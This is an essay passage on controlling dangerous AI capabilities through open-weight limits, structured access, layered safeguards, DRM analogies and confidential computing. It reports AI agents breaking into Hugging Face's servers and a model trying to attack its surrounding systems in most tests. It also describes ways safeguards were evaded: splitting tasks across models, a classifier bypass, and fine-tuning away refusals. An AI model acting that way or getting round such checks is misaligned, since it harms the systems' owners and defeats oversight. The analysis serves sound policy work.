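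More computation per question can mean letting the model try again. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to their results and estimated that the model would solve 75 per cent of the professional challenges at least once if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker searching published code for flaws on his own machine could tolerate that many failures, but one breaking into a live system probably could not, because the failed attempts might expose him.

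Repeated attempts are useful only if the attacker can tell which one succeeded. An attacker can quickly check whether an exploit works, but not whether a plan for a biology experiment does. As a substitute for such a check, the researchers had many copies of the model answer a biology question independently and took the most common answer. Adding copies did not improve the score.

Copies that divide up a job may do better than copies that vote. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models were better at hacking when one agent kept track of the work and delegated parts of it to others. They did not try this on gpt-oss, so their results don't show how much it could add.

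They had a stronger model, a forerunner of o3, attempt some of the challenges and trained gpt-oss to imitate its successful solutions, but gpt-oss did not improve. This was only one small experiment on a model that already had extensive training in using tools, so it doesn't show that imitation is generally harmless.

Much larger gains have come from developers that kept training their own models. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the later stages of training. Even without the hacking material, K3.1 Pro more than doubled K3's score on the company's hacking test. K3 was an open-weight model, so another developer with enough skill and computing power could have started from the same weights.

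The French company Mistral reports a similar gain in less time. Three weeks of extra training raised its Large 4 model's score from 28 to 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work done through typed commands.

These gains are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that extra training hardly improved gpt-oss at hacking. The most likely explanation is the scale of the training. OpenAI used a few hundred security puzzles, whereas Moonshot trained across hundreds of kinds of task and improved the general abilities that gpt-oss lacked. A test that imitates an attacker with a few million dollars is therefore weak evidence of what a large company or a government could do with the same weights.

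### How fast "weak enough" moves

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones have generally come down:

| Source of the estimate | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 5 to 22 months, depending on the task |
| Studies cited by Casper and colleagues, 2024–2025 | 6 to 12 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | about 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026, for two leading Chinese models on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |

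The estimates cover different tasks and models, so they do not form a single trend. On some tests the gap has almost closed, at least according to the developers' own figures. Moonshot AI reports a score of 65.7 per cent for K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

Suppose governments agree today on a level of capability that is too dangerous to share, and let developers publish anything below it. With a four-month lag, open models reach that level four months after closed ones. This delay would have happened without the rule, because until then no open model is strong enough to be withheld. After that, the rule works only if it restrains every developer in the world that can build such a model, because a single release ends the protection.

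If everyone did obey, the rule would share less and less of what AI can do. The UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the length of cybersecurity tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months gives a rough idea of how fast. A year after closed models crossed the line, they could handle tasks about

2^(12 / 4.7) ≈ 5.9

times as long as the longest that any open model was allowed to handle.

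The line also needs a safety margin, since people can improve a model after they download it. Suppose that tools and further training can double the length of task it can handle. Developers would then have to stop publishing at half the danger line. Open models reach that level one doubling time before they reach the line itself, which is

4 − 4.7 = −0.7 months

after the first closed model crosses it. The minus sign means that developers would have to stop about three weeks before anyone had built a model that was actually over the line. With a seven-month lag, they could wait until about 2.3 months after. Real progress is not this regular, but the calculation shows how easily a modest margin can use up the whole lag.

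By July 2025, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT Agent, a closed model, as High under its own threshold for biology. If open models trail closed ones by four months, they would reach that level around November 2025, and a twelve-month lag would put the date around July 2026. These estimates don't establish that open models did reach High, because a lag in general ability need not hold in biology. But a rule against publishing models at High might already forbid the most capable open models, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach that level if progress continued at a similar pace.

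The lag still gives useful warning. Testers can study a dangerous ability in a closed model for several months before anyone can download a comparable one, and software companies can use that time to fix flaws. In April 1946, the scientists hoped that denaturing would give other governments one to three years of warning.

### What developers decided in late 2026

Meta came closest to releasing only its weaker models. In September 2026 it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would open the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). On October 15 it published the weights of another version, Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the model had extra safety training because its weights would be open, and that it met the company framework's thresholds for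 release.

Meta also has a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary. Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, reports that Alexandr Wang, speaking for the company, cited security and performance reasons. Keeping the best model private also makes commercial sense, so it is hard to tell how much of the decision was about safety.

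Mistral briefly delayed releasing the weights of Large 4. When it unveiled the model in October, it planned to publish the weights on October 27, after giving cybersecurity experts and government authorities a version with fewer safety restrictions to test (Cybernews, *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*). Testing that version is better than testing only the model's refusals. The weights were out by October 29, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

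But Mistral kept training the model in the meantime and published the improved version. If the outside testers saw only the earlier version, they assessed a noticeably weaker model than the one people can now download. Mistral highlights in its announcement that the final model refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. Wallace and colleagues criticised this kind of evidence.

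Moonshot aims not to release open weights that extend the frontier of hacking ability. This is a marginal-risk rule, and it has the weakness described above. The Chinese government may also impose limits. The Indian Express reports that in October the government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that help find software flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and its effect on open-weight releases would depend largely on whether the final rules treat publishing a general model's weights as an export.

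No company in these cases clearly kept a model's weights private on safety grounds alone. Moonshot weakened its model, Mistral waited a few weeks, and Meta released one model's weights while holding back a stronger model.

### The case for publishing capable models

The strongest recent example of open weights helping defenders comes from Hugging Face, a model-sharing site that wanted to use AI to investigate after OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers in 2026. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus, wrongly flagged this work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

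More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that July that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and simulate attacks. They urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, though they acknowledged that open weights carry real risks. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought the opposite was at least as likely.

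The defenders' argument works better for software than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its software can release a fix, perhaps within days, and a capable open model could help thousands of small organisations fix their own programs. Human bodies cannot be fixed this way. For biology, Özcan and colleagues propose slower protections, such as stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The Hugging Face case shows that defenders need a capable model that will not block them, but it does not show that the model must be open. A developer might instead give trusted investigators special access through its servers.

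Research is harder to move onto somebody else's servers. Casper and colleagues note that DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Much of the evidence about unlearning and tamper resistance also comes from outsiders retraining public weights, which they could not have done through a chat window. Many of those experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, so a limit on the most capable releases would still allow much of this work. However, it would rule out checking whether the results hold for the strongest models.

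Another argument for open release is that a small number of companies should not control advanced AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said this, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. Mistral sells its open models to governments and firms that want to run AI on their own machines. Meta and Mistral both profit from this position, but the concern is reasonable, especially for countries with few AI processors of their own. Muse Spark Open runs on two high-end Apple desktop computers, so a university or hospital can use it without sending its data to anyone, but an attacker can also buy the computers needed to run it.

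A limit on the capability of released models would hurt these users more each year if the danger threshold stayed fixed while closed models improved. Everyone outside the companies that run closed models would need their permission to use a growing share of what AI can do.

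## Is access through a developer's servers a form of denaturing?

That permission is usually an account on the company's servers, an arrangement called structured access. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) presented this as a way to spread the safe uses of AI without the dangerous ones. The developer limits what people can do with the model and prevents them from getting around those limits by altering the model or building their own version of it.

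Shevlane points out that a file of weights is both information and a tool, so a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to rebuild it. Publishing only part of the information works badly. Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. The chatbot was unusable with the published files alone, but anyone who found a substitute for the missing code online had the complete chatbot.

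Structured access can also make data filtering unnecessary. Shevlane gives the example of a developer that does not want its model to diagnose patients. The developer could check who its users are and turn away anyone who wants a diagnosis, instead of removing medical text from the training data. The model would still contain the medical knowledge, so this is custody rather than denaturing.

### One model under two names

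Two products that Anthropic released on September 1, 2026 are the clearest evidence that structured access is not denaturing. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of these limits for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. According to Anthropic, the two have "identical model weights". Examining the weights therefore could not distinguish Fable from Mythos, whereas a laboratory can distinguish reactor fuel from bomb material by measuring a sample. Nachez, in *Same model, different safeguards*, explains that the difference between the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was also a layer that Anthropic applied when the model ran.

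The two products still differ greatly. In a test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. When a Fable user asks for something similar, Anthropic's software usually passes the request to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic therefore considers Fable 5.1 no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8. In effect, Fable users get a capability-limited release for the blocked tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and the newest model for other work.

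OpenAI also offers several levels of access to GPT-6 Astra, depending on how much it trusts the user. It rates Astra as "Critical" in cybersecurity, which means that with the right tools the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a public version that reviews code and repairs flaws but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit. A small group of testers gets the advanced functions, and OpenAI plans to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak programme.

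Attackers and defenders need many of the same skills, which defeats filtering because a model's weights cannot contain a skill for one group and lack it for the other. Tiered access avoids this problem, since a server can treat the same request differently depending on who sends it.

For an ordinary user, access through a developer's servers can meet the first two tests of denaturing, because it can block the dangerous capability and leave much of the useful capability. It fails the third test for the developer, who can easily restore the dangerous capability by switching the safeguards off.

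### Comparison with the Atomic Development Authority

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) proposed both custody and denaturing. The Authority would keep the dangerous plants and stockpiles in its own hands and lease denatured fuel to nations. Structured access resembles only the custody part of that plan.

A model's answers are most like the electricity from the Authority's plutonium plants. People outside the plants would have benefited from the electricity while the plutonium stayed inside. But nobody can make a bomb out of electricity, whereas a model's answer can itself be dangerous. Unlike a power station, a company that sells answers therefore has to check what it sells.

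*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* described dangerous work as "far less dangerous when carried on not by competing nations" but by an organisation that acted for all of them. It did not claim that plutonium became harmless once the Authority owned it. Rival companies control access to today's AI. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI regards sales of AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so it earns money when it decides to trust a defender.

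A developer can also have accidents with a model it keeps on its own servers, because securing the weights does not stop the model itself from taking unauthorised actions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, nobody had stolen a model from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) treats unauthorised action by the model as a separate danger from misuse by customers. OpenAI put models in a simulation of the evaluation that had led to the break-in and gave them a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, tried to do so in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra in none. That is encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself.

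### The layers around a model

A company that runs a model for its customers can use six kinds of protection, listed here roughly in the order a user encounters them.

*Identity checks* determine who gets an account and which version of the model it can use. Anthropic vets biologists for Mythos 5.1 and plans to do the same for security specialists. OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk. These checks are only as good as the company's information about its customers, and in June 2026 Anthropic had no reliable way to verify a user's nationality in real time.

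*Refusal training* is the only one of the six layers inside the weights. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Refusal training may do more of the work than the outer layers suggest. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives results for three versions of GPT-5.6 on requests for advanced cybersecurity work:

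| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, for the public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber safeguards, for approved defenders | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for more advanced research | 95% |

Removing the outer safeguards hardly changed the result, so the model itself must have declined nearly all of these requests. The outer layers probably matter more against people who try to trick the model. But if so much of the protection is refusal training, someone who stole the weights could remove that training with a little fine-tuning.

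*Classifiers* are separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic's cybersecurity system works in two stages. A simple detector monitors the model's internal state during every conversation, and a second AI model examines whatever the detector flags and helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic sets the system to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a trick that gets slightly past the classifier usually reaches only harmless material. This also blocks some of the ordinary work of programmers and defenders.

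*Monitoring* looks for patterns across many requests, because someone can divide a harmful job into parts that each look innocent. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic hired to attack Fable 5.1, tested it for about 74 hours, using more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a working exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by asking Fable for harmless-looking pieces and using a weaker model for the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done about as well by themselves. A classifier that checks one conversation at a time may miss a job divided this way, which is one reason OpenAI has widened the context it monitors for high-risk users.

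*Account removal* ends a rule-breaker's access, but that person keeps what they have already learned and, without good identity checks, may return under another name.

*Later correction* lets the company change any of these layers after release. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that within weeks the company trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. The new classifier also blocked harmless programming work more often. Anthropic later loosened the restrictions, and Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for flaws. It still blocks the same search in compiled programs, where the source code is hidden, because attackers need that skill more often than defenders do.

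The consultants never settled how the Authority could take back an activity it had wrongly classed as safe, but a company with the model on its own servers can do it overnight. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, very little of this remains:

| Layer | After the weights are downloaded |
|---|---|
| Identity checks | Gone. The developer may choose the first recipients, but not the people they copy the file to. |
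| Refusal training | Remains until somebody fine-tunes it away. |
| Classifiers | Gone, unless the downloader chooses to run them. |
| Monitoring | Gone. |
| Account removal | Gone. |
| Later correction | Gone for existing copies. The developer can change only its next release. |

Shevlane considers ways to keep some control over copies of a model on users' own machines, including encrypting the weights, but calls this an "uphill struggle" and prefers access through the developer's servers.

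### How custody fails

Theft of the weights would be the most complete failure, since the thief would permanently have the model without the developer's safeguards. An auditor can discover that a kilogram of plutonium is missing by weighing the stock, but a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, so the developer has to detect the copying itself. If it doesn't, it may keep improving its classifiers while someone else runs the same model without any.

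People can also get into a restricted service without stealing the model. A blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), describes how members of an online group reached Claude Mythos Preview, which was meant only for selected partners, by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access. This is less serious than stealing the model, because the company can shut out an intruder who has no copy.

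Imitation is slower. A rival sends a model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Shevlane suggests limiting the number of questions each user may ask. Anthropic has gone further by having a weaker model handle requests that look like attempts to copy Fable 5, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

A model trained to imitate another learns mainly what appears in the other's outputs, as Lee and colleagues found when they distilled unlearned models. A rival model that copies a well-guarded service should therefore learn little of the blocked material directly. But it can still get better at programming and reasoning, and much of a model's hacking skill seems to come from those.

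People can misuse a model through ordinary accounts, without stealing or imitating it. Those behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 used Claude as customers do. A developer can close such accounts once it notices them, but that does not recover files an intruder has already copied from a victim. Better classifiers make such misuse harder but do not rule it out, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

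Outside testing gives some evidence of how hard it is now to get past the safeguards. Gray Swan, another testing company, built an automated attacker and gave it 200 harmful or borderline questions to put to Fable 5.1. It obtained useful information on two, both borderline. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Fable 5 and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong. These results concern attackers who use the service, and a thief with the weights would not face most of those safeguards.

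### Losing access

Structured access protects against misuse partly because the developer can cut users off. This is also a serious drawback for users who have done nothing wrong, since they can lose access too.

SpaceX finished buying the company behind Cursor, a popular programming tool, on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it intended to stop supplying Cursor with its models, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. Cursor would get no new models in the meantime. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Elon Musk's companies had broken contracts before. It added that Astra's capabilities gave it more responsibility for how people used the model.

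OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of misuse in the announcement. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform as "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. The practical damage looked small because OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of Cursor's traffic, and users could still connect their own OpenAI accounts or go through a cloud company. A firm that had built its whole product on one model would have been much worse off.

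The suspension of Claude Fable 5 affected many more people and came without notice. Anthropic released the model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, after learning of the Amazon report, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it, even inside the United States. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Since Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, it turned the model off for everyone.

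Willison (2026) had a program send Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute that evening. The program received a reply just before 6:58 p.m. Pacific time and, at 6:59, an error message with instructions to use Opus 4.8. Anthropic restored the model on July 1, nineteen days after the order. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce.

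Anthropic argues that the bypass exposed nothing unusual, since several weaker models could find the same flaws. If that is right, a minor failure was enough to cut off every user in the world. Even if the government had good reason to worry, a hospital in another country would have lost the model over a dispute it had no part in. The order could not have cut people off from a published model, because they would already have had copies on their own machines.

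### Would states accept this?

Nations that leased reactor fuel would have been less exposed than those that rely on a foreign company's servers for AI. The consultants expected power reactors to need new fuel only "from time to time", so a government that quarrelled with the Authority could have kept generating power while it negotiated or looked for another source. A government that relies on a foreign company's server has no such reserve. The company's control is much tighter than the Authority's would have been over a licensed reactor, which makes the arrangement safer for everyone else but harder for the recipient to accept.

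Buying from several companies would protect a government against a decision like OpenAI's about Cursor, but it would help less against an order like the one in June if all the suppliers answer to the same government. Access is already uneven. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain American organisations for the time being, so defenders in other countries had to use weaker tools. Researchers within the same country also have unequal access. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends common rules for who gets into access programmes, so that the programmes don't deepen existing inequalities among researchers.

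Another objection is that the keeper or its software has to examine what users send in order to detect misuse. A defence ministry that asked a foreign model to look for weaknesses in its networks would reveal those weaknesses to the keeper. Shevlane thinks monitoring can preserve privacy, but a government would have to trust the keeper to monitor that way.

In reply to the complaint that structured access concentrates power, Shevlane argues that giving everyone the weights leaves each person free to use the technology but gives them no say over how others use it. He adds that free availability does not always help the weak. Handcuffs, for example, are easy to buy but mainly help the police, who have the legal right to use them. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for those who control access.

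This is a good argument within a country, where citizens can press their government to regulate a company, but it is much weaker between countries. The American government could order Anthropic to suspend a model, but a government elsewhere could not order it to keep the model running. Most states would probably accept such dependence for office work and programming, where they could switch to another model if they lost access to the first. They have strong reasons to refuse it for their armed forces or the defence of their power grids.

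### An international keeper

Shevlane proposes a shared hub that would host models from many developers and apply common standards to decide who could use which abilities. It is meant mainly for university laboratories and small companies that cannot run such a service themselves. Governments could go further and have an international body like the Authority run the hub. That body could publish its rules, promise notice before cutting off anyone's access, and hear appeals. Member states would then depend on an organisation in which they had a vote.

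The servers would still have to be in some country, which could seize them or switch them off. The consultants faced the same problem with plutonium plants, which is why they wanted the plants spread across countries. They would also have treated any seizure as a danger signal that called for immediate action.

Spreading copies of a model would keep the service running if one host withdrew, but it would make theft more likely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each site has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, and that the risks are independent. With one site, the annual risk is 2 per cent. With ten it is

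1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.18,

or about 18 per cent. A thief who robbed one of ten equal plutonium stores would get a tenth of the stock, while a thief who copied the weights at one of ten sites would get the whole model. A host government that seized its own site would get the whole model too. The arrangement that best protects members from being cut off is therefore also the one that gives most people a chance to take the model out of custody.

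An international keeper would also need a model good enough for governments to depend on. The Authority's monopoly would have left nations with no alternative, but a shared AI service without a monopoly would compete with private companies and with models that anyone can download. If its model were worse than the best open models, a government could download a better one that no outsider could switch off.

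## What does copy protection show about locks that travel with the product?

A government that refuses to depend on a foreign server might still accept a locked model on its own machines. The developer would hand over the weights in a form that runs only on approved hardware and on agreed terms. Publishers have sold films, music and games in much this way since the 1990s, using digital rights management (DRM). Its record shows how long such locks last once many people have them.

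Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, while the sender and the recipient both have the key. In every DRM system, the recipient is also the person the publisher wants to restrict. The buyer of a film has to be able to watch it but not copy it, so the publisher has to put the key, or a device that uses it, in the buyer's home.

### The DVD lock

The film studios adopted the Content Scramble System (CSS) in 1996 and began selling DVDs in early 1997. CSS encrypted the film and stored the keys partly on the disc and partly in the player, according to the Southern District of New York's decision in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000). Hundreds of manufacturers received licences, on condition that they protected the technology and built players that could show a film but not copy it.

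In late September 1999, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, and two people he had met online discovered the keys. They wrote a program called DeCSS that removed a film's encryption with virtually no loss of quality. Within months, hundreds of websites claimed to offer it.

CSS had lasted about two and a half years, but for much of that time few people had a reason to break it, because films were too large for most people to store or send. According to Biddle, England and colleagues in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, CSS failed very soon after compression improved, disks got bigger and connections got faster. They made the same point about other DRM systems of the time, which had often lasted for months or years but mostly protected material that interested few people. A safeguard on an AI model may likewise look durable until the model is worth attacking.

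### One copy supplies everyone

Biddle and his three co-authors worked at Microsoft, which was itself developing copy protection, and presented their paper at a workshop on DRM in 2002. They used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied files, from swapping discs to online networks. Their argument rests on three assumptions:

1. Some users will be able to get any widely distributed item in a form they can copy.
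2. People will copy it if they can and if it interests them.
3. Fast connections link those people.

A lock can stop nearly every customer from copying a product and still fail, because once one expert removes it, everyone else can download the result without any expertise. A 2002 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model.

Biddle and colleagues also distinguished weak locks, where the same attack works on every device, as it did with CSS, from strong locks, where each device needs a new attack. Even with a strong lock, breaking one device exposes everything that device could open. This matters more for AI than for films, because a studio has thousands of films to protect, while a thief may want only one model.

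The paper acknowledges limits to this argument. If people share files only within small, isolated groups, even a weak lock can be highly effective, because a copy made in one group doesn't reach the others. Large files also spread more slowly, and companies mostly obey the law. The size of a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would discourage many home users from downloading it. But people who share AI models already have searchable public sites, and a well-funded attacker can manage a large download.

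Biddle and colleagues excluded military and industrial secrets from their darknet argument because the owners of those secrets don't distribute them to the public. A model that a developer licensed to a dozen governments would be closer to such a secret than to a DVD. As the number of recipients falls, the argument applies less and the arrangement becomes more like custody.

They also warned that stronger protection could reduce sales, since a locked song is less useful to its buyer than an unrestricted free copy. AI developers face similar competition. If a safeguard makes an open-weight model noticeably worse, as TAR did, honest users can download a rival's model instead.

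### Weeks for games, years for a console

Game publishers aim for less than the studios did. Most of a game's sales come soon after its release, so a lock can pay for itself by delaying pirated copies for a few weeks. The leading product is Denuvo, which dates from 2014 and now belongs to the security company Irdeto.

William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, estimated how much revenue publishers keep when copy protection delays a crack. He studied 86 games protected by Denuvo and released between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*. Slashdot's *The True Cost of Game Piracy* reports that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20 per cent of its revenue, while one that appeared after six weeks cost about 5 per cent. After twelve weeks, according to Heise's *Games*,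 so little revenue remained that publishers could remove the lock with almost no loss. Volckmann had no sales records and estimated sales from player counts and user reviews, so the percentages are approximate, but the decline over time matters more here than the exact figures.

Denuvo worked partly because each game used to need its own crack, which could take months of skilled work. That changed in early 2026, when pirates found a way to deceive Denuvo without removing it from each game. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* reports that copies of major games began to appear within hours of release instead of weeks. Later that year, Maruccia's *Denuvo may have reached the end* reported that every known PC game with Denuvo had a crack or a working bypass, except for a few virtual-reality titles that still lacked a proper one. Irdeto promised countermeasures,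 which may delay the piracy of new games again but cannot recall the copies of old ones.

A long record of copy protection schemes being broken slowly and one at a time was poor evidence about how the next break would happen. Likewise, a single discovery could defeat a defence in every AI model that shares it, including models released years earlier.

Locks in hardware have sometimes lasted much longer. Microsoft's Xbox One went on sale in 2013, and the first major break came more than 12 years later, when the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented it at a conference, according to Pure Xbox (2026). Microsoft had designed the chip, the software and the online service together, and could send fixes to consoles people already owned.

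TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked* explains that the attack is too complicated for widespread use and works only on the original version of the console. But Microsoft cannot fix it with an update. When the attack appeared, the company had been selling a newer console for more than five years. The Xbox One's protection also held up unusually well. TechSpot notes that a hardware attack on its predecessor, the Xbox 360, had succeeded years earlier.

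### Can a program hide how it works?

A perfect software lock would make special chips unnecessary. Programmers have long tried to build one by obfuscation, rewriting a program so that it does the same job but nobody can understand the code. In the strongest form, called a "virtual black box", the code would reveal only what a person could learn by giving the program inputs and reading its outputs. A developer could then publish a model with its refusals built in, and a downloader would learn no more from the file than from using the model through a server.

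In 2001, Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method can do this for every program. The proof uses two programs built around a pair of long secret numbers, a and b:

- C returns b if its input is a, and returns 0 for any other input.
- D takes another program as its input, runs it on a for a limited time, and returns 1 if the answer is b. Otherwise it returns 0.

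Suppose someone can only send inputs to C and D and read the answers. He has almost no chance of guessing a, so he cannot tell C from a program that always returns 0. But if he has the code of both, he can give C's code to D, which returns 1. Scrambling C's code doesn't prevent this, because the scrambled version must still turn a into b, and D checks only that. The code therefore reveals something that the inputs and outputs alone do not. Barak and colleagues combined the two programs into one, so the result also applies to single programs.

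The theorem rules out a general tool that provides the strongest guarantee for every program. It doesn't prove that nobody could obfuscate a language model, because the proof relies on programs built specially to defeat obfuscation.

Cryptographers have since proposed ways to achieve a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs of the same size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, their obfuscated versions should be impossible to tell apart in practice. This guarantee is useful in designing other cryptographic systems, but it doesn't ensure that any particular fact about a program stays hidden, and the known constructions are far too slow for a model with billions of weights.

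Even if obfuscation were perfect, users could still look for jailbreaks with nobody monitoring them, and could train another model on the model's answers.

### What the law adds

Governments backed these locks with laws against breaking them. The World Intellectual Property Organization's Copyright Treaty of 1996 requires its members to provide effective legal remedies against people who circumvent copy protection. The United States did so in 1998 with the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans breaking a lock that controls access to a work and supplying tools to break one. Repeat offenders face criminal penalties of up to $1 million or ten years in prison, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2002).

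DVDs were the main early test. The studios sent warning letters to websites that offered DeCSS, and some sites removed it. In January 2000 the studios sued the publisher of a hacker magazine, who had put the program on his site. He argued that people needed such tools to use films lawfully and that computer code was protected speech. The Southern District of New York accepted that code can be expressive but held that Congress could still regulate what it does. The court ordered him to stop offering the program and linking to other sites that offered it. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 2001, according to The IT Law Wiki.

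The studios won the case, but the program stayed in circulation. Biddle and colleagues observed that it had spread across websites, discussion groups and even T-shirts, although the Act made supplying it a crime. They thought legal action worked better against central services. Lawsuits effectively closed Napster, a music-sharing service that relied on a central index, but networks without one were harder to stop.

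Lawsuits can also frighten the few people who can break a difficult lock. In September 2026, VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) reported a lawsuit against a cracker known as Voices38. Ten days later, Sobiraj (2026), in *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an*, reported that another group, DenuvOwO, had announced it was disbanding after Irdeto asked a court to help identify Voices38. DenuvOwO had released many of that year's bypasses. If so few people supply the cracks, losing one group could slow the release of new ones, but others can learn from methods that are already public.

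A similar ban for AI might persuade model-sharing sites to take down models with their safeguards removed, and most companies would probably comply. It would have little effect on a foreign intelligence service or on someone already planning a mass killing. Lawmakers would also have to protect researchers, because the best evidence that AI safeguards fail comes from outsiders who broke them. The 1998 Act has exemptions for encryption research and security testing, and an AI version would need broader ones.

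### Weights that run only on approved chips

The closest AI equivalent of a console's lock is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted while a computer is working on it. A locked model could run on a customer's machine in four steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the customer the file.
2. A protected area in the customer's chip sends the developer cryptographic proof that it is genuine and is running approved software. This is called attestation.
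3. The developer checks the proof and sends the key in a form that only the protected area can read.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside that area, runs the model and releases only the answers.

The lock restricts how people can use the model but doesn't alter what the model knows, so it doesn't denature the model.

This lock still has an advantage over DRM for films, because the customer wants only the model's answers and the weights never need to leave the chip. A film has to leave the player to be watched, and what leaves is the product itself. The remaining risk is that someone imitates the model's answers, which *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls an open problem for many uses of AI.

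Companies already sell much of the necessary technology. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes processors from Intel and Nvidia that keep weights encrypted throughout the system, so that a data centre's operator can run a model without being able to read or alter it. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) cites a resulting slowdown of under 7 per cent for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and almost none for one with 70 billion. Microsoft offers a service of this kind, and Anthropic has published its own approach, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026).

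Other proposals would tie the lock to the user's hardware. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) suggests licensing weights to a single device so they won't work on another, an idea its authors believe is new. Gomes describes DistilLock, which keeps a company's model in a protected area of the user's device, where the user can train a smaller model from it without seeing the original weights. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses chips that would not operate at all without a valid licence.

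Such a lock could ease one objection to foreign servers, because the developer would not see what users send. If the approved software included classifiers, they would also run on the customer's machine.

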